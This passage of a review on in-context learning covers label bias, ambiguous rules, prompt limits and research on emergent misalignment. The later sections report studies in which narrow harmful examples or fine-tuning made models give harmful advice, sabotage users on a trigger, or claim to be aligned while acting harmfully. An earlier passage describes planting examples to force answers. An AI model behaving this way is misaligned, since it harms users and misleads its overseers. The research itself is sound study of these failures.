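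This doesn't refute the Bayesian account. As Liu acknowledges, a constant label is evidence for a constant answer. If an ordinary list is equally likely to have a cat or a dog at each position, eight "cat" labels in a row will turn up about once in 256 lists, but a list labelled only "cat" will produce them every time. Liu also considers it significant that Qwen3-8B got 42% of dogs right after seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none after eight "cat" labels. A Bayesian's answers should change sharply there too, because a single "dog" rules out the rule "always cat".

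Nonsense labels in the examples can be evidence that the next answer will also be nonsense. Suppose that one text in a billion uses code words as labels, and that a code word is a million times as likely in such a text as in an ordinary one. After two code words, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the text uses them as labels, so the reader should expect another code word rather than an ordinary label like "dog".

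Liu's own test with four animals shows that the list of answers isn't closed. These are the probabilities that three models gave to the correct answer, "dog":

| Labels in the eight examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Balanced | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Random | 22.5% | 46.1% | 31.2% |
| Cat, bird and fish only | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
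| Cat only | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Llama and Qwen gave "dog" more than a third of the probability although no example had that label. Unlike nonsense words, three animal names are evidence that the answer can be a fourth animal. In the row without examples, "dog" had almost no probability, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer should be one word. The 0.2% figure for nonsense labels therefore means that they didn't raise the probability of "dog", which was already too low for them to reduce much.

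Liu's other argument is based on the network's intermediate layers. After eight "cat" labels, the logit lens (which reads an answer from an intermediate layer) gave the right animal almost every time in layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, but never by layer 14. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account concerns only the model's output, and a network that assigns weights to "name the animal" and "always cat" may well compute the animal first. Accuracy also fell to 49% in the late layers when the labels were balanced.

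The practical risk is greatest when software chooses the examples. A system that retrieves examples similar to the new input may return several with the same label, and anyone who can plant examples in its collection could force an answer. The usual chat format may offer some protection. With plain prompts, the gaps between balanced and one-label examples were 52 to 87 points for two instruction-tuned models. The chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved erratically in that format.

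Examples also narrow the wording of an answer. Without examples, three models gave "very" a probability below 0.1% as the first word of an answer about sentiment. After eight examples labeled "very positive" or "very negative", they gave it 74% to 98%. The same effect could make longer writing repetitive, but Liu's tests cover only two-word labels and provide little evidence about models that reason before they answer.

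### How many rules fit a few examples

Even if the examples show every possible answer, they may not show what the answer depends on. A review has countless features unrelated to its label, such as whether it mentions a drink or contains an even number of words. If a feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the probability that it matches the labels of n examples perfectly, either directly or in reverse, is 2^(1−n). Multiplying by the number of features gives the expected number of false rules that fit:

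| Examples | False rules from 100 features | False rules from 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 78 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

The prior eliminates most of these coincidences, because few people sort reviews by whether the number of words is even. More examples eliminate most of the rest.

Adding more examples doesn't help rule out a feature that always accompanies the label. If a user takes all the happy reviews from one website and all the complaints from another, even a thousand examples can't show whether the label means the mood or the website. The prior determines which interpretation the model uses, as with the perfect copies in Resisting Correction. Wentworth raised a similar objection to teaching values by example, since what people approve of usually coincides with what is good.

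*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on this kind of problem. Each test sentence has two features. "The researcher is in the museum", for instance, has a human subject and an indoor location. The label, X or Y, depends on only one of the two features, and one example of each label isn't enough to show which. Without a hint, people and many of the models scored about 50%. But people, unlike the models, were right every time when the label depended on a negation such as "may not", apparently because their prior already favoured that feature.

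People scored perfectly on five of the six tasks when an instruction named the feature. Two large instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Plain GPT-3 did poorly even at its largest size, as did the smaller tuned models, so both size and tuning seem to have been necessary.

Tamkin and colleagues also left the feature unnamed and gave up to 20 examples. If the two features vary independently, the formula above gives a 1 in 16 chance that both still fit after five examples, and about 1 in 500,000 after 20. An ideal learner would guess until the examples ruled out one feature, and then always be right. Every model did considerably worse. Text-davinci-002 beat the human participants, who may have got tired or distracted over the 20 sentences.

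Fine-tuning made plain GPT-3 much better at handling this ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 272 prompts from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference, so the model apparently needed practice choosing between two plausible rules.

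### Choosing between rules in real text

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, did a similar test with ordinary text. In one prompt, every example labeled 1 was a positive film review and every example labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows which rule it has picked up, because the sentiment rule gives 1 and the topic rule gives 0.

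The prompts had 16 examples. Both the largest plain GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a tuned model, strongly preferred sentiment to features such as topic, length or final punctuation. On toxic comments, neither model showed a clear preference. On natural language inference and yes-or-no questions about a passage, the plain model tended to follow superficial features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the tuned one followed their meaning, as the usual task requires.

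Si and colleagues then tried to make the models follow the less usual feature. They used four methods, one at a time: label words that name the feature, an instruction, an explanation with each example, and new examples that rule out the usual feature. The last method replaced eight of the 16 examples. The table shows how often the answers followed the intended feature, averaged over all the datasets:

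| Change to the prompt | Plain GPT-3 | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight examples that rule out the usual feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction didn't help the plain model but raised the tuned model's score by 24 points. Every kind of wording worked better on the tuned model than the eight decisive examples, which brought it only to about an even split. If each example multiplied the odds in favour of the intended rule by 19, as in the earlier calculations, eight examples should have multiplied them by 17 billion. So either the model's prior against that rule was enormously strong, or the model got very little evidence from each example.

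Averages hide large differences between features. These are text-davinci-002's scores on natural language inference, again for the less usual feature:

| Change to the prompt | Government text or fiction | Contains a negation | Length | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 39.2% |
| Label words that name the feature | 95.5% | 33.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% |
| Instruction | 70.7% | 63.4% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
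| Explanations | 76.4% | 43.8% | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| Eight examples that rule out the usual feature | 66.0% | 35.4% | 40.1% | 51.9% |

Changing the label words made the model sort passages by genre almost perfectly, but nothing made it sort reliably by length or shared words. Si and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for features related to meaning. The model may also have been bad at judging length and word overlap, so that the examples gave it little evidence, as in Bornschein and colleagues' route puzzle.

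Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their scores don't measure how often current models pick the wrong rule. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on the model, and naming the intended rule in a sentence is usually easier than finding examples that exclude the other one.

### Order, frequency and recency

A prompt also contains patterns that its author never intended. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues reported that models favour the label that appears most often in the examples and the one that appears last. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Yao Lu and colleagues examined how much the order of the same examples can matter.

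Favouring the most common label in the prompt can be sensible when the examples have the same proportions as the data. If three quarters of the example reviews are positive, the next review may well be positive too. But users often choose examples for variety or convenience, so the proportions may not match. Favouring the last label makes sense only if the answers tend to come in runs, which they don't when the order is arbitrary.

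The 2021 remedy was *calibration*. The model first reads the examples followed by an input with no content, such as "N/A", which shows which label it leans towards before it has anything to judge. Dividing by these probabilities corrects for the lean:

calibrated score of y = p(y | D, x) / p(y | D, "N/A")

For instance, a model might give "negative" 70% and "positive" 30% when the input is "N/A". If it gives "negative" 60% and "positive" 40% for a real review, the calibrated scores are 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for "negative" and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 for "positive". The answer changes to "positive", with a probability of 61% once the scores are scaled to add up to one.

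Calibration adjusts each label by a factor that stays the same for every input. It can therefore remove a general preference for "negative", but if the examples have made the model stop distinguishing between inputs, calibration can't restore the distinction. In Liu's experiments, it corrected the label bias in an arithmetic task but left a 40-point gap between balanced and one-label examples on dogs and cats.

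Liu also found that the order of examples had an extreme effect. With seven examples labeled "cat" and one labeled "dog", the model still got no dogs right when the "dog" example came first, but scored 100% when it came last. This is better evidence against a simple Bayesian account than the nonsense labels are, because the order of independent examples shouldn't affect a Bayesian's conclusions. The result also fits Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, where old evidence quickly lost influence.

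Liu suggests ending a prompt with one correctly labeled example that differs from the rest. The 100% score only weakly supports this advice because it covers only dogs, and the model may have switched from calling everything a cat to calling everything a dog. It would be safer to balance the labels and average the answers over several orders so that no label always comes last, although this requires more model runs.

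### Rules too long to show by example

Some tasks have so many rules that a few examples can't cover them. *Information extraction*, for example, involves marking the people, events and relationships in a text according to a detailed manual. *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why?* (2023) tested language models on 18 such tasks, which take ordinary people several hours to master. With examples in the prompt, the models mostly scored less than half as well as the best existing systems.

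The paper gives three reasons: the models didn't understand the context precisely enough, interpreted the categories differently from people, and handled long texts badly. Only the second is clearly a failure of the examples to convey the task. For instance, a manual may define "attack" to include a lawsuit, and a model given no such example will use the word's ordinary meaning.

If a manual has 50 rules and each applies to one case in 50, a prompt with 16 random examples would illustrate about 14 of the rules. Illustrating every rule at least once would take about 225 examples. Even then, a single case rarely shows where a rule stops applying.

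Fine-tuned models did reasonably well on the same 18 tasks, so the paper blames how developers had trained models to follow instructions, rather than any basic limit. Further instruction tuning on such tasks improved results notably. Newer models can also read far longer prompts, with room for the whole manual, so the 2023 scores don't show how well these models would do.

A prompt still needs a minimum length to be able to specify any arbitrary rule. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, count the possibilities in the simplest case, where the user enters one token and the model replies with one. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign a reply to every input. A prompt of n tokens can select at most Vⁿ of them, so n must be at least V to cover them all. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such as the first LLaMA, the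 prompt would need at least 32,000 tokens, which is as long as a list of the replies to every input.

Nobody needs most of these assignments, because useful rules have patterns. A short prompt is enough when the prior already favours the right one.

### What a prompt can and can't change

The counting argument applies to any program that reads a prompt. Petrov and colleagues also found a limit specific to transformers, which follows from the fact that a head's attention weights add up to one. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share that position i gives to token j of the user's input. If a prompt of one token comes before the input and takes a share Aᵢ₀, the other shares become

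new Aᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (1 − Aᵢ₀)

If the head gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, a prompt that takes half the total leaves them with 30% and 15%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. Within that layer, the prompt can draw attention to itself, but it can't change which words of the input get more attention than others. Its effect on the head's output is to mix in something that comes only from the prompt:

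new output = Aᵢ₀ × v + (1 − Aᵢ₀) × old output

Here v is a vector that doesn't depend on the input. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change how the head compares words.

Petrov and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training very small transformers on lists of digits. On these models they tried *prefix-tuning*, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Prefix-tuning is more flexible than any prompt made of words, so ordinary prompts should fail wherever it does.

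- A network with one attention head learned to sort lists in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%.
- Another network had learned four tasks and chose between them at random. Prefix-tuning made it do whichever one the researchers wanted, with at least 90% accuracy.
- A deeper network had learned the same four tasks, which included sorting and adding one. Prefix-tuning got it to sort a list and add one to each number, a new combination, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it appears.

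The digit-counting task isn't especially hard, since a small change to the weights of a four-layer network brought accuracy to 92%. A prefix with the same number of adjustable values got 0%. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine abilities from training but can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns. This is close to Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples locate abilities, and it adds a mechanism to explain it.

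The conclusion is weaker for large models because the strict limit holds only within a single layer. The next layer receives altered vectors, so its attention can change, though Petrov and colleagues argue that it can't change as freely as under fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention considerably in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed it more, but that they still performed badly. It attributes the poor performance to another cause. A large model also has many more attention patterns to draw on than a network with one head. The heads that Gao and Gao traced can look up a label even if the model has never seen it used that way, so learning an arbitrary label doesn't require a new attention pattern.

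Two other proofs reach different but compatible conclusions about what a prompt can make a transformer do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, no prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer reproduce certain sets of two input-output pairs. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function when given the right prefix. This doesn't contradict the first result because they choose the head's weights in advance to suit every function, then change only the prefix.

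The proof works by turning the prefix into something like a list of examples. Each prefix vector stores a sample input aₖ and the correct output for it, f(aₖ). The head then averages these outputs, giving more weight to samples that resemble the new input x:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ f(aₖ) · exp(λ⟨x, aₖ⟩) / Σₖ exp(λ⟨x, aₖ⟩)

The inner product ⟨x, aₖ⟩ measures the similarity between x and aₖ, and a larger λ concentrates the weight on the closest samples. With enough samples, the weighted average approximates the function as closely as desired. The head needs no prior knowledge of the function because the prefix supplies all the information about it.

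The proof guarantees success, but with a prefix that can be impractically long. Its length grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the allowed error and m is the dimension of the input space. Even at m = 8, the smallest dimension the proof covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by about 10¹¹⁴. A shorter prefix might be enough, because Petrov and colleagues don't claim that their bound is the best possible. They also say that the weights needed for general functions of whole sequences are highly unlikely to arise from training on real data.

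*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that even a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if given the right prompt. But the proof uses prompts made of freely chosen vectors, and a person typing words can produce only the vectors that belong to tokens. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. This result is also limited in practice, because it shows that such a transformer exists in principle and doesn't establish anything about commercial models.

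So prompting isn't inherently too weak to teach a new task, but a user can't count on finding a prompt that does. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position through a Bayesian analysis in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They find that for some target tasks no prompt gives the best possible predictions, so achieving them requires changing the weights. Petrov and colleagues leave open which functions a prompt can make a real pretrained model compute.

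## When narrow examples change conduct on unrelated questions

Examples can also leave it unclear how far a pattern extends. If every example in a prompt gives reckless advice about money, the model might then give reckless advice only about money, or about everything. *Emergent misalignment* is bad conduct on unrelated questions that results from bad training data or examples in a narrow area. Researchers first noticed it after fine-tuning.

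### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended both on the flaws in the code and on whether there was an innocent reason for writing them.

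In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in every field caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme among its suggestions.

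A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and showed no general misalignment beforehand, became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning. This suggests that the fine-tuning did not simply wear away GPT-4o's safety training. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had become more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

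### The same effect without training

Afonin and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that harmful examples on a narrow topic can have a similar effect when they appear only in the prompt. They explain this as a conflict between safety training, which favours a harmless answer, and following the context, which favours an answer that continues the examples' pattern. Consistent with this explanation, telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

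Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, object that "context" is too vague a term. A prompt can contain model answers, documents, records of earlier conversation and the output of software tools, and each can influence a model for different reasons. The type of prompt Afonin and colleagues used presented harmful text as questions with answers, followed by a new question and an empty space for the reply. Any effect could come from reading the harmful text or from being prompted to write more of it.

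### Eight answers presented in two ways

Liu and colleagues separated these by keeping the harmful answers the same and changing how they presented them. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, and worked as follows:

1. Take eight harmful answers on one topic, either risky finance or extreme sports.
2. In one version of the prompt, present them as the assistant's replies to users' questions. In the other, leave out those questions and present the answers, word for word, as documents to consult.
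3. Ask 64 further questions, most of them on other subjects.
4. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.
5. Repeat this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each topic.

Gemini gave misaligned replies more often when the answers appeared as examples, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The rate was higher in all ten sets for both topics.

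Some of the 64 questions were close to the topics of the examples, so Liu and colleagues also analysed a stricter set of 35. They had removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or a person in acute distress, without looking at the results for individual questions. These are the percentages of misaligned replies:

| Topic of the harmful answers | Questions | Presented as examples | Presented as documents |
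|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The effect was almost as large on unrelated questions. One user, for instance, felt isolated after moving abroad. When the prompt presented the harmful answers as examples, Gemini advised the user to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. When the prompt presented them as documents, Gemini replied that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning some of the language.

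The grader was a language model, so Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged 31.3% of the replies misaligned after finance examples and 26.3% after sports examples, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. The grader caught 85% of the replies they judged misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others, so its mistakes can't account for the gap.

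The result also held for 35 new questions and four layouts of the prompt, with gaps of 51 to 68 points. Those questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits, so the higher rates don't mean ordinary users would see misconduct that often.

### What makes the model continue the pattern

Examples differ from documents in several ways at once. To find out which differences matter, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial answers in eight ways:

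| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, then a new question | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, described as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, described as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Record of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Record of an assistant's answers, with a request to imitate them | 52.3% |
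| Documents, with a request to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when a label showed that the answers weren't examples to follow. The document format became the most harmful when Gemini was told to imitate the documents.

Gemini gave many misaligned replies only when the documents were harmful and the prompt asked it to imitate them. Liu and colleagues wrote a safe counterpart to each harmful answer, on the same topic and within two words of its length. After the safe documents, Gemini gave no misaligned replies to the 35 unrelated questions, with or without the request to imitate. After the harmful documents, the request raised the rate of misaligned replies from 0% to 54.3% for finance and from 1.4% to 54.3% for sports.

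The effect of narrow examples matters for software that retrieves documents and adds them to a prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, and gave Gemini the same eight retrieved documents either as evidence or as behaviour to follow. When Gemini was given them as behaviour to follow, unsafe answers to questions on the documents' topic rose from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. The finance documents had a much weaker effect on other topics, where 7 of 256 replies were misaligned, compared with none when the documents were given as evidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

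When a system message, which has priority over the user's text, described the inserted text as untrusted evidence, misaligned replies fell from between 40% and 56% to zero in all four tests, each with 105 replies. However, the tests used fixed wordings, and someone trying to get around the message might find other wordings that work.

### Differences between models

Grok 4.1, from xAI, showed a smaller effect. It gave misaligned replies 10.9% of the time after financial examples and 12.5% after examples that stated false beliefs, but never after the corresponding documents. Kimi K2.5 gave misaligned replies 6.2% of the time after the false-belief examples, but showed no clear gap between financial examples and financial documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies.

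The zeros come from a small screening test with 32 replies per condition. If a model's true rate of misaligned replies were 6.2%, like Kimi's, 32 independent replies would include none about 13% of the time. These results make an effect as large as Gemini's very unlikely in these three models, but the test could have missed a small one.

Grok also treated sources differently than Gemini did. In another test, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into a real chat history, either as the assistant's earlier turns or as a tool's output. In some versions, the final message asked the model to continue in the same way.

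| Model and topic | Assistant's turns, no request | Assistant's turns, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request whether the answers came from the assistant or the tool, while Grok mostly refused to imitate a tool. The difference for Grok is large, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The rates are also less certain than in the main experiment. A person who checked a sample of these replies judged all 11 of Gemini's replies to the request misaligned, but the grader had flagged only two.

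Open models mostly refused or became incoherent instead of adopting the pattern, even with up to 128 examples. Fine-tuning can still cause emergent misalignment in them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 pieces of bad advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 21% to 27% of the time, depending on the field. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model gave misaligned answers only 2.7% of the time with eight financial examples in the prompt, compared with 2.0% for documents.

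A topic's effect in fine-tuning may not reliably predict its effect in a prompt. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical advice, 34.5% on finance and 27.3% on sports. Gemini's rates were similar with finance and sports examples in the prompt, but only 4.7% with bad medical examples. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differ.

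Adding examples didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini. With two, four or eight financial examples, about 40% of its coherent replies were misaligned. The figure fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64, while refusals became more common. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, further examples of a pattern can only make that pattern more probable. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice is also a sign of manipulation, which safety training teaches a model to resist. But the test used only one set of examples, so the decline may be due to the particular examples added. Other research has found that long runs of harmful examples can weaken safety training.

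### Who gives the next answer

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the effect of training on an answer, they ask what sort of character would give it. Someone who slips security flaws into code without telling the user is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The broad misalignment disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits this explanation because someone who writes such code on request is only being helpful.

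The Bayesian account extends this idea to prompts. Suppose a model allows for three kinds of speaker: one careful, one reckless only about money, and one reckless about everything. Eight pieces of reckless financial advice make both reckless speakers more probable than the careful one. But both reckless speakers would give the same financial advice, so the examples leave the odds between them unchanged, as the perfect copies did in Resisting Correction.

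If the prior makes general recklessness four times as probable as recklessness about money alone, the model should assign a probability of about 80% to reckless advice on an unrelated subject once the examples have ruled out a careful speaker. If those odds are reversed, the probability is 20%. On this account, the examples show that the speaker is reckless about money, and the prior determines how likely that recklessness is to extend to other subjects.

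It also explains why documents had so little effect. A careful assistant and a reckless one are equally likely to receive a document that someone else wrote, so the document is no evidence about which one is answering. Models can differ because their training gave them different priors. If training has made a reckless assistant extremely improbable, eight examples may not be enough to overcome that prior.

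In real models, financial examples increased misalignment on 21 of the 35 unrelated questions but not on the other 14, so no single ratio describes how far the effect spread.

Several results support the idea that the prompt affects what kind of speaker the model imitates. When the prompt described a misaligned character but included no examples, Gemini gave misaligned replies 68.8% of the time for a finance character and 42.2% for a sports character. Eight examples in the same experiment produced lower rates, 41.4% and 23.4%. Gemini must therefore have learned such characters in training, and examples are one way to bring them out, much as URIAL's examples bring out a polite assistant in a base model.

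In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to play one of 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the model's internal activations had moved from those of its usual assistant persona, the more often it answered harmfully, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance did not fully explain the difference between roles, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

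The chat histories are harder to explain. Without a request to continue, an assistant's own harmful turns produced misaligned replies at most 4.8% of the time, though they should be the clearest evidence of its character. On the same 35 questions, examples laid out as a transcript within one message produced misaligned replies 58.1% of the time for finance and 62.9% for sports. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that Gemini predicts who will give the next answer, and this need not be the speaker who gave the earlier ones. Training may have made it behave well in a real chat even after a harmful turn, while a transcript inside a message doesn't signal a real chat.

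### Simpler explanations

Gemini may only have been doing what the prompt asked. When a prompt asks a model to keep the attitude and decision rule of some harmful answers, a model that gives harmful replies on other topics is following the prompt. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following predicts the results of those tests, including the harmless replies after safe text.

This explanation is weaker for the main experiment, where the examples came without any request to imitate them. An empty space after eight answers does suggest that a similar answer should follow, but it doesn't specify in what way the answer should be similar. A reader could continue the pattern by being reckless about money and sensible about loneliness, so the model still needs some expectation about which traits go together.

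That expectation could be about style instead of character. The advice to cut off everyone at home is drastic, like much advice on extreme sports, and a model might copy the drastic style without representing a reckless person. The existing tests can't rule this out. Misconduct that doesn't resemble the examples, such as lying after examples of reckless sports advice, would be stronger evidence for character. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways, so a single misalignment score, like the one Liu and colleagues used, is a poor way to settle the question.

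Liu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They found a direction in its internal activations that tracked the combination of harmful text and a request to continue. But pushing the model along that direction didn't reliably change its behaviour, so the direction may be a by-product.

Forgetting is another possible explanation for the effect of fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that new training may partly overwrite safety training, so that the model falls back on patterns from pretraining. If so, "toxic persona" might just be another way to say that harmful words have become more probable. In their tests, fine-tuned models tended to score worst on questions where the pretrained model also scored badly, although the average correlation was only about 0.3. Forgetting can't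 explain the effect of a prompt, however, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

### Answers and documents in training

Fine-tuning on answers also has a different effect from fine-tuning on documents, though less consistently. Vetter and colleagues collected web pages that strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, many of them about villains or domination. They turned the pages into replies to invented user requests, keeping the original content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 5% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the higher rates came with a lot of incoherent text. When the models were instead fine-tuned on new requests and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with little incoherence.

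This could be due to the form of the answers or to a language model's wording. Zhang and colleagues' results point to the form, because models they fine-tuned on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site still became broadly misaligned. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some. Forgetting probably plays a part with the upvoted answers, since a good chemistry answer is no evidence of a malicious character.

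Training a model on text about other people can make its own behavior harmful. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write stories in which one human character asks another for advice. In some of the stories, a trigger leads the adviser to sabotage the person asking. Even when these made up only 1.7% of the stories, the model itself often gave harmful advice in conversations that contained the trigger. The trait may have carried over because the adviser resembles an assistant.

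The way models describe themselves is also hard to reconcile with the idea of one consistent bad character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The second group may reflect a malicious character that lies about itself, or fine-tuning may have changed how these models answer questions without changing how they describe the assistant.
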